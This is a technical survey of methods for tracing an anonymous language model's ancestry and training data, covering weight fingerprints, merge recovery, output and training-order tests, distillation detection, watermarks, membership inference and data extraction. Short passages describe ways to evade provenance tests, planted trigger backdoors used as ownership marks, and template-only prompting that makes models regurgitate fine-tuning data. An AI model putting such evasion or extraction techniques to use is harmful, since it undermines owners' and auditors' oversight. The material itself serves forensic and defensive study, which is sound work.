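If the team has no particular ancestor in mind, it could test every base model it can download, but this takes a lot of data and increases the risk of a chance match. The usual correction is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates, which lowers it from 0.01 to about 0.0003 for 37 candidates. A test with 99 shuffled copies can never reach this lower threshold, but the matching test easily can if the models are related.

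A search is quicker with fingerprints, which are measurable features of the weights that fit in a small file. The examiner computes the suspect model's fingerprint and compares it with a stored collection. A simple fingerprint is the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. Plotted by layer, these values form a curve. Bin Adil and Aamir cite correlations between curves of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and above 0.9 for derived ones. A comparison of such curves was the evidence in the dispute over whether Huawei had derived its Pangu model from one of Alibaba's.

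However, models can have similar curves without sharing weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. Some pairs had independent origins, some had the same base model, and others came from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in size but have a similar design and training process. Models with the same base had very similar curves, but the similarity scores of same-series and independent pairs overlapped. A fairly high correlation may therefore mean only that two developers trained their models in similar ways.

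Chen and colleagues separated these groups better with a curve of the overall size of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). When weights average about zero, this size is nearly the standard deviation times a constant, so the improvement may come mostly from adding the MLP matrices. Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models scored 0.479 on average, between the averages for independent and same-series pairs. The measure could help the team guess who made its model, but not whether the maker reused weights.

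A more direct method is to measure the cosine similarity of the weights themselves. The similarity is close to 1 after light fine-tuning, but heavy retraining reduces it, and the method can't compare models of different shapes. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B had a similarity of 0.999 with Vicuna, a light fine-tune, and 0.505 with Llemma. Its score was zero with two pruned descendants, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B and 2.7B.

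Wang and colleagues' own method, GhostSpec, uses the singular values of products of each layer's attention matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in each of its main directions. GhostSpec compares the large ones because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values. It can also compare models of different depths by looking for the best match between their layers. It gave Llemma a score of 0.953 and the two pruned models 0.889 and 0.905.

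On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987 and weight cosines reached 0.901, where 1.0 would mean no missed relatives and no false matches. Wang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method using the same pairs, so both scores are probably optimistic. GhostSpec also gave high scores to some pairs with no documented connection. Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, from different companies, scored 0.78, not far below the 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B and its coding version. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs but not in which directions, so different matrices can have similar singular values.

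In August 2026, Thakur and Khoury proposed the centered residual signature, a fingerprint that keeps the directions. Most transformer layers add their result to their input instead of replacing it. For each MLP layer, the researchers multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming weights to get a square matrix M, which does not depend on the order of the hidden units. Training makes M resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This happens in every model, so the resemblance cannot be used to identify ancestors. A test based on it alone had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than guessing.

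Thakur and Khoury therefore remove the common part by subtracting the average of M's diagonal entries from each diagonal entry. They then compare the resulting matrices by cosine similarity. Suppose two unrelated models have the matrices [−3, 1; 0, −3] and [−3, 0; 1, −3], where semicolons separate rows. Their cosine similarity is about 0.95, almost entirely because of the −3s. After the subtraction, each matrix has a single 1 in a different place, and the similarity is zero. The lineage score is the average similarity over all layers.

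When compared with Llama-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven independent models with compatible architectures was 0.0004. This gap is much clearer than GhostSpec's, but the method works only for models with the same depth and width. The formal guarantee is weaker than the gap suggests, because exceeding the threshold gives a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1) when the threshold is the highest score among n independent models. For seven models, that is 1/8.

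Once the team has identified an ancestor, it may want to know how much the uploader changed it. Most fingerprints can't measure this because they score close to 1 for any fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues compare the leading 256 directions of each matrix and average the scores of those that have shifted most. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a set of instructions, the score was 0.976, and with the full set it was 0.889. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. From a low score, the team could infer that the uploader had done substantial further training, but not what the training was for.

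### A search from sampled weights

Bin Adil and Aamir combined several of these signals in modelDNA, a tool they released in July 2026. It can download only the parts of a model it needs, because a safetensors file begins with a list of its matrices and their locations, and Hugging Face lets users download selected parts of a file. For a 7B model, modelDNA reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. This takes about two minutes and doesn't require a graphics processor.

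For each matrix, the tool samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The blocks' positions look random but depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. This makes the cosine similarity of the samples a good estimate of the similarity of the full matrices. The fingerprint also contains the standard deviation curves, some of the largest singular values, and short lists of weights that rescale signals between layers. It takes up about 1.5 MB.

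The tool compares the suspect model with 37 base models and combines the signals into a probability for each. If it can't compute a signal, for instance because two models have different shapes, it fills in the average value for unrelated pairs, so that missing evidence doesn't count in favor of a relationship. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains and labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It also reports a tie when two related base models fit about equally well, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. Bin Adil and Aamir designed it this way because they consider reporting a false match worse than missing a real one.

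modelDNA's perfect AUROC was measured on 13 true pairs and 107 unrelated ones, among models whose makers had documented the parent. For every true pair, the tool ranked the right parent first among eight candidates. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66, at which the tool would have abstained. The test left out wrong parents from the right family, such as a later version of the true parent, so the result doesn't show how often the tool can tell close relatives apart.

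Bin Adil and Aamir tested two difficult models separately. One was a copy quantized in a format the tool couldn't fully read. The tool abstained but still ranked the true parent first. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match and noted the difference in depth. If the team got this result for its own model, it would also have to read the note, because "no match" alone could look like evidence of independent training.

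Cisco's Model Provenance Kit searches a larger collection of about 150 base models. In the company's own test, it misclassified 4 of 111 pairs, all involving drastic changes such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. The tool ignores tokenizers when judging whether models are related, since independent models often use the same one. However, Cisco says its quick first stage can classify two models as related because their architecture specifications are identical. The team should check any such match by comparing the weights, because models with no common ancestor can share an architecture, as OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7B do.

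### Recovering the recipe of a merge

If the suspect model is a merge, it can resemble several candidates at once. The team would then want to know which models went into it and in what proportions. Let y be a list of weights sampled from the suspect and x₀, x₁, …, xₖ the weights at the same positions in the candidate parents. Most merging methods give something close to a weighted average,

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ, with α₀ + α₁ + … + αₖ = 1.

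Least squares estimates the α's by minimizing the sum of squared errors, but small errors can change the answer completely. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base, with cosine similarities above 0.99 to each other, so very different proportions fit almost equally well.

Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by using the fact that the proportions add up to one. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − … − αₖ and moving x₀ to the left gives

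y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₖ(xₖ − x₀).

If x₀ is the common base model, each difference on the right is the change that fine-tuning made to x₀ to produce one parent. These differences are usually nearly perpendicular, so the proportions are easy to separate. With a single difference, the least-squares solution is α₁ = (y − x₀)·(x₁ − x₀) / |x₁ − x₀|².

A base model with the weights (10, 10, 10) might have two fine-tuned versions with the weights (11, 10, 10) and (10, 12, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.993. A merge of 70% of the first version and 30% of the second has the weights (10.7, 10.6, 10). Subtracting the base leaves (0.7, 0.6, 0) for the merge and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) for its parents. The parents' shares of the merge are therefore 0.7/1 = 0.7 and 0.6/2 = 0.3. These add up to 1, so the base's own share is 0.

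The researchers tested the method on two merges whose creators had published the recipes. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tuned Mistral models in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The method estimated the overall proportions as 0.644 and 0.356. Its layer-by-layer estimates had a correlation with the published values of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the MLP matrices. The main error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical, so no method could tell their contributions apart.

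Monarch-7B's published merge proportions are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but labeled the result ambiguous, because it reports a merge only when the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. NeuralPipe's mixture removed 78%, but Monarch's removed only 22%, partly because its creator used a merging method that randomly drops some of the parents' changes. A lower threshold would produce false reports of merging, since an ordinary fine-tuned model can reach about 25% by chance when the examiner adds an irrelevant second parent.

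The proportions are meaningful only if the list of candidates includes the model's direct parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B, the method gave it a proportion of 1.000. When the list contained only earlier ancestors, the method gave one of them 0.44, which reflects distant relatedness rather than a proportion anyone used to make the model.

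### Which model came first

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so the team can't determine from a low p-value whether its model descends from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B descends from it, or both come from a third model. Distances to other relatives can help. If the team's model is much closer to the chat version of Llama-2-7B than to the base, the chat version is more likely to be its direct relative, but the team still can't tell which one descends from the other.

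Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen looked for a feature of the weights that changes steadily during training, and chose kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during fine-tuning for a specific task. So if one model was fine-tuned from another for a specific task, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

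The MoTHer method calculates the distances between all the models in a collection and adds a penalty to any link that breaks the kurtosis rule. It then finds the family tree with the lowest total. On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five families, it got 94% of the links right, including their direction. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it placed all but one correctly. But the examiner has to specify whether each model's last training was general or specialized, and the team doesn't know this about its own model.

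MoTHer did much worse on larger collections from Hugging Face. In the 2025 atlas study, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that it identified the correct parent for 33% of the models in a Qwen family, 19% in a Llama family and 51% in a Stable Diffusion family. Their new method reached 79%, 80% and 85% on the same families. It uses upload dates to decide which of two related models is the parent, because in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent appeared first. It also assumes that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. Without this assumption, accuracy for the Llama family fell to 37%.

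The date rule may be less reliable for a model like the team's. The 99.73% figure comes from models whose uploaders named a parent, and they would normally name one that was already public. Someone could also publish a copy of a private model before its owner releases the original. If the suspect appeared a year after a well-known relative, descent from that relative is the natural explanation, but the evidence for that direction is the release dates rather than the weights.

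### What a search can miss

A search can find only relatives of the models in its reference set. modelDNA's 37 base models and Cisco's 150 leave out most of the models on Hugging Face, and neither set can include a company's unpublished models. These gaps matter less for popular model families, because a fine-tuned model will usually match its family's base model even if its direct parent is missing. A model descended from an obscure or private base may have no match in the set.

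Distillation leaves no link in the weights if the student starts from new random numbers. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments with small GPT-2-type models, distilled students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, about the same as independent models, even though their answers had become more similar to the teachers'. Some students start from part of the teacher's weights, and tests can then detect the relationship. For example, Zhu and colleagues' second test linked DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 with a value of about 10⁻⁶³.

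The benchmarks are also small, and models from the same few families appear in many of them. A method that misses one in five related pairs would still find all 13 in a set of 13 about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on that many pairs doesn't rule out such a high miss rate. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers thought were robust. A failed match is therefore weaker evidence that two models are unrelated if someone may have disguised one of them.

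If the model matches none of the candidate ancestors, the team can't conclude that the uploader trained it from scratch. Pretraining a 7B model is expensive, so if the uploader is an anonymous account with no record of such a project, it is at least as plausible that the model descends from one the team didn't check.

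## Inferring ancestry from a model's outputs

The team has all 7 billion weights of its anonymous model, but sometimes it must compare the model's outputs, rather than its weights, with those of other models. Comparing weights can't link a distilled student to its teacher if the student began from random weights, and it may miss a descendant that was heavily retrained. Some companies also offer their models only through an interface that returns text, so the team can't compare their weights.

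### Counting matching next tokens

A fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same word as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) built a test on this tendency in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give the two models being compared the same unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and count how often the most likely next token is the same. They avoid sentences with an obvious continuation because nearly all models would agree on them.

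No fixed rate of agreement proves descent. Among the small pretrained models in one benchmark, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, but two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64%, although neither descends from the other. The test therefore needs a baseline from control models, which are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. The controls should have a similar purpose to the candidate parent. If the candidate writes code and the controls are general chat models, ordinary agreement between two coding models will look like evidence of descent.

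In this invented example, the suspect and the candidate parent agree on 560 of 1,000 prompts.

| Control model | Agreements with the suspect | p-value against the candidate's 560 | Required p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.017 |
| B | 430 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.025 |
| C | 515 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

The p-values come from a z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error. For control C, the difference is 0.045 and the standard error is √(2 × 0.5375 × 0.4625 / 1,000), or 0.0223. The result is 2.02, which gives a p-value of 0.022.

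Nikolić and colleagues correct for the number of controls with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2, and the largest at most 0.05. The candidate counts as a parent only if all the comparisons pass, as they do here. With the same rates but only 300 prompts, the p-value for control C would be 0.13, so the test would not identify the candidate as a parent.

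The 5% limit covers only sampling error, not cases where the suspect really does agree more with the candidate but for a reason other than descent. The only way to learn how often such cases occur is to try the test on models with known parents.

The researchers tested this on two benchmarks. One had 10 pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tuned descendants, and the other had 57 pretrained models below 1 billion weights and 383 descendants. The test had to pick the parent from all the pretrained models. With 500 prompts, its precision (the share of reported parents that were correct) was 100% on the first benchmark and 95% on the second, and its recall (the share of true parents it found) was 81% and 56%. With 2,000 prompts, recall rose to 89% and 77%, but precision fell to 98% and 92%. More prompts make smaller differences significant, including differences between models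 that are merely similar.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second.

### Agreement without descent

The main objection to the method is that two models can agree because they learned from the same text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Pythia, a family of research models. Two of the 1.4B Pythia models were trained separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models chose the same next token for 79.8% of prompts taken from the Pile. One of the first model's fine-tuned descendants agreed with it on only 77.1%, and ten control models agreed with it on 49% to 65%. The z-test gave the two independent models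 a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, so the method would have declared one the parent of the other.

The examiner could add a control trained on the same data, which would raise the baseline, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that such a control can hide real descendants. Chatbot answers published on the web raise the same difficulty, because two developers who collect the same chatbot's answers will end up with models that share some of its habits. For the anonymous 7B model, a high rate of agreement is a good reason to download the candidate and compare weights, but it is weak evidence of descent if the team can't rule out shared data.

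Prompt format can cause the opposite error. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tried the next-token method on 770 pairs of models. When they queried each model in its recommended format, which for chat models meant using the chat template, the AUROC was 0.556, little better than guessing. When they used plain text for every model, it was 0.988. A team running the model on its own computer can leave out the template, but a user of a commercial chat service usually can't.

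Zhang and colleagues' own method depends less on format. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and select 40 to which the candidate parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers is probably related to the candidate parent. For example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so for 10. Across all 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. An uploader who knew about the method could retrain a model on such questions to change its answers.

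Qiu, Zeng and colleagues found in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) that methods which compare the suspect model with one candidate ancestor at a time produced more false positives as the number of candidates grew. They instead test whether the closest candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the group as a whole. If it is, they add it to a set of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out. With 50 candidates that included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average. Closely related models could still enter the set by mistake.

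REEF, one of the methods in their comparison, uses the models' internal activity instead of their answers. The examiner runs the same texts through both models and records the activations, the numbers passed between layers, in matrices X and Y with one row per text. After centering each column on zero, a measure called centered kernel alignment compares them:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change it, and the models can have different widths. But REEF needs white-box access to both models, and a high score has no exact p-value to separate descent from similar training.

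PhyloLM arranges many models in a family tree by comparing their outputs. *READER* (2026) places it among the methods that infer evolutionary relationships from how models behave. Such a tree could help the team choose candidates, but its branches show similarity, which doesn't prove descent. The two Pythia models would probably be next to each other on it, and a distilled student could be next to its teacher without having inherited any of its weights.

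### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order of the training examples, which independent runs don't share because developers normally shuffle their data at random. A model predicts examples from late in training slightly better than early ones, so its predictions retain a faint trace of the order. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains visible under the new.

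The examiner takes a random sample of the original developer's training passages and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the examiner subtracts an independent reference model's score for each passage, then computes the rank correlation between the adjusted scores and the passages' positions in training. If the suspect model is unrelated to that training run, every order of the passages is equally likely and the p-value is exact, even if the suspect learned from the same passages.

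The correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers published the training data in order. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 to 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Most of the clear failures were 1.4B models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. For one OLMo model, the test still detected the order of the first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

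The training-order test easily separated the two Pythia models that had produced misleading results on the next-token test. Each had a p-value of around 10⁻²³ for its own training order, and the p-values for the other model's order were 0.15 and 0.96. The training-order test also revealed a probable labeling error. A 2.8B Pythia model listed as trained on the deduplicated data had a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that data and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original data.

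Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a suspect model through an interface would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of one OpenAI model. If the interface returns only text, the examiner can estimate the probabilities by sampling. With one sample for each of 3 million prompts, the test still gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model.

An examiner can even test text for signs of ancestry without access to the model that wrote it. The examiner retrains copies of the candidate ancestor on reshuffled data from the last part of its training, then checks whether the original predicts the text better than the copies do. In experiments with very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. A version that needs less compute, which counts phrases shared with the training data, required hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A low p-value may not always mean that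 the suspect inherited weights, because text alone can reveal the training order. A student model trained on enough of the ancestor's text might also produce a low p-value, though the study did not test this.

The developer must have recorded the order of its training data and be willing to share it or run the test, but doesn't have to keep the order secret. The team could test for descent from Pythia or OLMo today. To test for descent from a model whose developer doesn't disclose its training data, the team would need that company's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such companies release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

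### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

A model may predict a teacher's text well just because the text is easy to predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much better the suspect model predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the model did. Suppose the earlier version's average prediction error is 1.2 on teacher A's text and 0.6 on teacher B's, and the suspect's errors are 0.7 and 0.5. The suspect still predicts B's text better, but it has improved by 0.5 on A's and only 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

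In all 19 controlled cases, this method picked the right teacher from four candidates. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. However, the method depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. With only R1's final answers, it identified R1 in none of the seven cases. Many companies hide or summarize the reasoning of their commercial models.

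It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the suspect's teacher, because the examiner needs a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. A threshold set using other students of the same teachers classified 83% of cases correctly. Accuracy fell to 61% for a teacher that was not used to set the threshold. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

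Finding the earlier version is also a problem when the model is anonymous. If the team has identified the model's ancestor by comparing weights, it can use the ancestor as the reference. If the model was trained from random weights, there may be no reference, even though this is when the team most needs evidence from outputs. Rawat and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They had to use the much older GPT-2 XL as the reference and called their conclusion highly uncertain.

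In a preliminary study, *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) estimated error rates by fine-tuning 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then compared how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning with how well each group did. A single question barely separated the groups, with an AUROC of 0.67 at best, but the combined evidence from 500 questions separated them perfectly. With 50 independent copies, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02.

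This result comes from favorable conditions. The examiner knew the base model and training procedure, and used questions from the suspect's training data. A teacher's owner might find those questions in its records of customers' queries, but a team examining anonymously uploaded weights has no such records. The study also included no suspects that had learned from a different teacher's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the test can tell one teacher from another.

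### Marks planted by the owner

Some developers prepare for these disputes by marking a model before release, for example by training it to answer a secret prompt with a random string. An unrelated model would produce a particular string of 64 random bits about once in 10¹⁹ attempts, so a match is very strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the marked one, provided the secret hasn't leaked. The mark is a harmless backdoor, but an examiner who found its trigger by chance might mistake it for sabotage.

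A developer can also watermark a model's text by using a secret key to influence the choice among plausible tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a trace of the key. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. To test a suspected student, they compare its answers with text that the teacher writes under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the answers match the real-key text better than the text from every decoy, the p-value is 0.001.

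In a trial on 1,200 students of a watermarked teacher, one test detected 79% of the students under the easiest watermark setting to detect and 45% under the hardest, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) aim to strengthen the trace a teacher leaves in its students by having the teacher choose the tokens that will make a future student easiest to detect.

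A watermark match shows that the suspect model learned from the teacher's text, but not how the uploader got that text, which other people may have posted online. The match also doesn't show whether the suspect inherited the teacher's weights.

A team that finds no mark in its model has learned almost nothing about the model's origin. Most developers may never have marked their models, and only someone with the secret prompt or key can look for a mark. Further training may also have removed any mark. Even when a watermark was used, Chang and colleagues' test missed more than half of the known student models in the hardest setting.

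## Inferring what a model was trained on

The team may know little about the training data even if it has traced its anonymous 7B model to a known ancestor. It might ask whether the data included a particular text, such as one of the team's confidential documents, or what mix of languages, code and other material the data contained. It would also want to know the purpose of the last fine-tuning, because the uploader probably controlled that step.

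### Testing for a single text

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it).

Training a model on a text lowers its loss on that text, so a low loss is some evidence that the text was in the training data. But almost any model has a low loss on a standard software license, and a model may have a high loss on an unusual poem even if it was trained on that poem.

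The likelihood ratio attack corrects for this. The examiner trains many reference models on random halves of a large text collection, so about half of the models are trained on any given text. Suppose the models trained on a certain text have an average loss of 2.90 on it and the others 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. Assuming the losses follow a bell curve, a loss of 2.88 for the suspect model is about 16 times as likely if it was trained on the text as if it wasn't.

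In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference with reference models on a scale that few others could match. They pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the models were trained for one pass over an amount of data typical for their size, the AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Methods that skip the reference models are weaker, so these figures are roughly the most they could achieve under the same conditions. The team assessing the weights can't run the stronger attack, because it would have to pretrain 128 models of 7 billion weights.

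Texts are easier to detect when the model has trained on them repeatedly. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts seen late in training were also easier to detect than those seen early, because the effect of a text fades as training continues. The training-order tests of ancestry rely on the same fading.

A test with an AUROC of 0.7 can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections if few of the candidate texts were in the training data, as with tests for rare backdoors. If 100 of 100,000 documents were in the data and a test detected 50 of them, a false-positive rate of 10% would add 9,990 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.1% would add about 100. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores for one of their models and found that 287 were not in its training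 data. Half of all the candidate texts in that experiment were members. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the texts with such high scores would have been members.

### Why early results looked better

Several earlier studies reported an AUROC of about 0.8 for membership inference on large language models. Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups mentioned different events and names, so a test could separate them without detecting whether the model had been trained on them.

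When Duan and colleagues instead took both groups from the same collection, for Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, the usual tests did barely better than chance. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), they attributed this to the size of the data, which the models were trained on about once, and to near-duplicates. If a model was trained on a press release from one website, it is hard to call a copy on another site with a different headline a non-member. An examiner can guard against the earlier mistake by training a classifier to separate the two groups using only the texts, not the suspect model. If the classifier succeeds, a membership test's success on the same texts is little evidence that the test detects training data.

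Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data because there is less of it and training often repeats it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If fine-tuning has still made the correct tokens more probable, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the method detected 66.3% of the texts used in fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier method detected 17.5%. The team could try this with the ancestor it has identified as the pretrained version, though GPT-2 is small and old, and results may differ for a 7B chat model.

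These figures also assume that nobody tried to mislead the test, but the anonymous uploader had the opportunity to do so. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) found that someone who can tamper with the training data can make membership tests perform well below chance.

### Testing a whole dataset

Evidence that is weak for a single text can become strong when combined across many texts. Suppose being in the training data shifts a text's score by only 0.05 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.51. If the team compares 1,000 suspect texts with 1,000 texts that were certainly not in the training data, the expected difference has a p-value of about 0.13. With 10,000 texts in each group, the p-value is about 0.0002.

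In dataset inference, as described in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), the examiner computes several membership scores for each text, learns on part of the data how best to combine them, and runs a significance test on the rest. In the paper's example, an author suspects that a company trained a model on their books, and a trusted third party gets access to the model's token probabilities. A team that has downloaded the weights can compute those probabilities itself.

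As *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) points out, the p-value is meaningful only if the comparison texts are unseen and come from the same distribution as the suspect texts. Pooling amplifies any other difference between the two groups just as it amplifies membership. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) lists five comparisons between sets of blog posts in which the suspect set was not in the training data, and dataset inference wrongly reported membership in all five. It proposes having a language model write the comparison texts, which removes the need to find unseen ones but requires correcting for the differences between real and synthetic writing.

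*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version for models that return only text, and reports that it can fail if the suspect model trained on less than half of the dataset. The larger limitation for the team is that all these tests start from a dataset it already has. The team could check for its own documents or a published benchmark, but not for data it doesn't know about.

### Getting a model to repeat its data

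A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage must have learned it somewhere. If a model typically gives each correct token of an unfamiliar text a probability of one in ten, its chance of producing 50 particular tokens in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰. Extracting a passage can therefore prove that its text was in the training data, but not which copy, since the model may have been trained on a quotation.

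*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimates before the study. This encouraged them to give a model a short passage from one highly memorized book and let it continue by itself, and they were able to reconstruct the book.

That method requires the examiner to already have part of the text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, needed only the chat template. Developers normally introduce the template's special markers in the later stages of training, so a model associates them with the data from those stages. The researchers prompted OLMo 2, whose training data is public, with only the start of the template, up to where a user's message would begin. The model then wrote the message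 itself, and they repeated this a million times.

Many of the results closely matched real fine-tuning examples. One was an arithmetic problem with the same question, answer and explanation as a training example but different wrong options. Its similarity to that example was 0.986 when measured by a model that compares meanings, but 0.699 by character matching, which is too low to count as memorized by the usual standard. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching undercounts such cases by a factor of at least ten. However, a close match in meaning is weaker evidence than a long verbatim passage, because a model that has learned a common type of exam question can write one that closely resembles an example it was not trained on.

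The method also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model whose developers used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of training the model to imitate given texts, but the model still repeated some of its training questions word for word.

Failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly placed among the top 1,000. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Chat training can also hide what a model has memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT tended to reply to a passage instead of continuing it and might decline to recite its training data, though the researchers still extracted some. The team can at least remove the first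 obstacle by giving its model raw text without the chat template. Some backdoor scanners also use extraction to look for leaked poisoning examples.

### What the tokenizer reveals about the mixture

The team's download includes a tokenizer, and most tokenizers contain a record of their own training. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text into one token, repeating this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that each merge constrains what the mixture of text could have been, because the merged pair must have been the most common at that step.

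In this invented example, a tokenizer's training text contains only English and code.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 4 |
| space + space | 1 | 30 |
| i + n | 15 | 8 |

Let a be the share of English. If the first merge is "th", then 20a + 4(1 − a) must be at least a + 30(1 − a), so a is at least 0.58. If the second merge is the double space, it must be at least as common as "in", so a is at most 0.61. Together, the two merges put the share of English between 58% and 61%.

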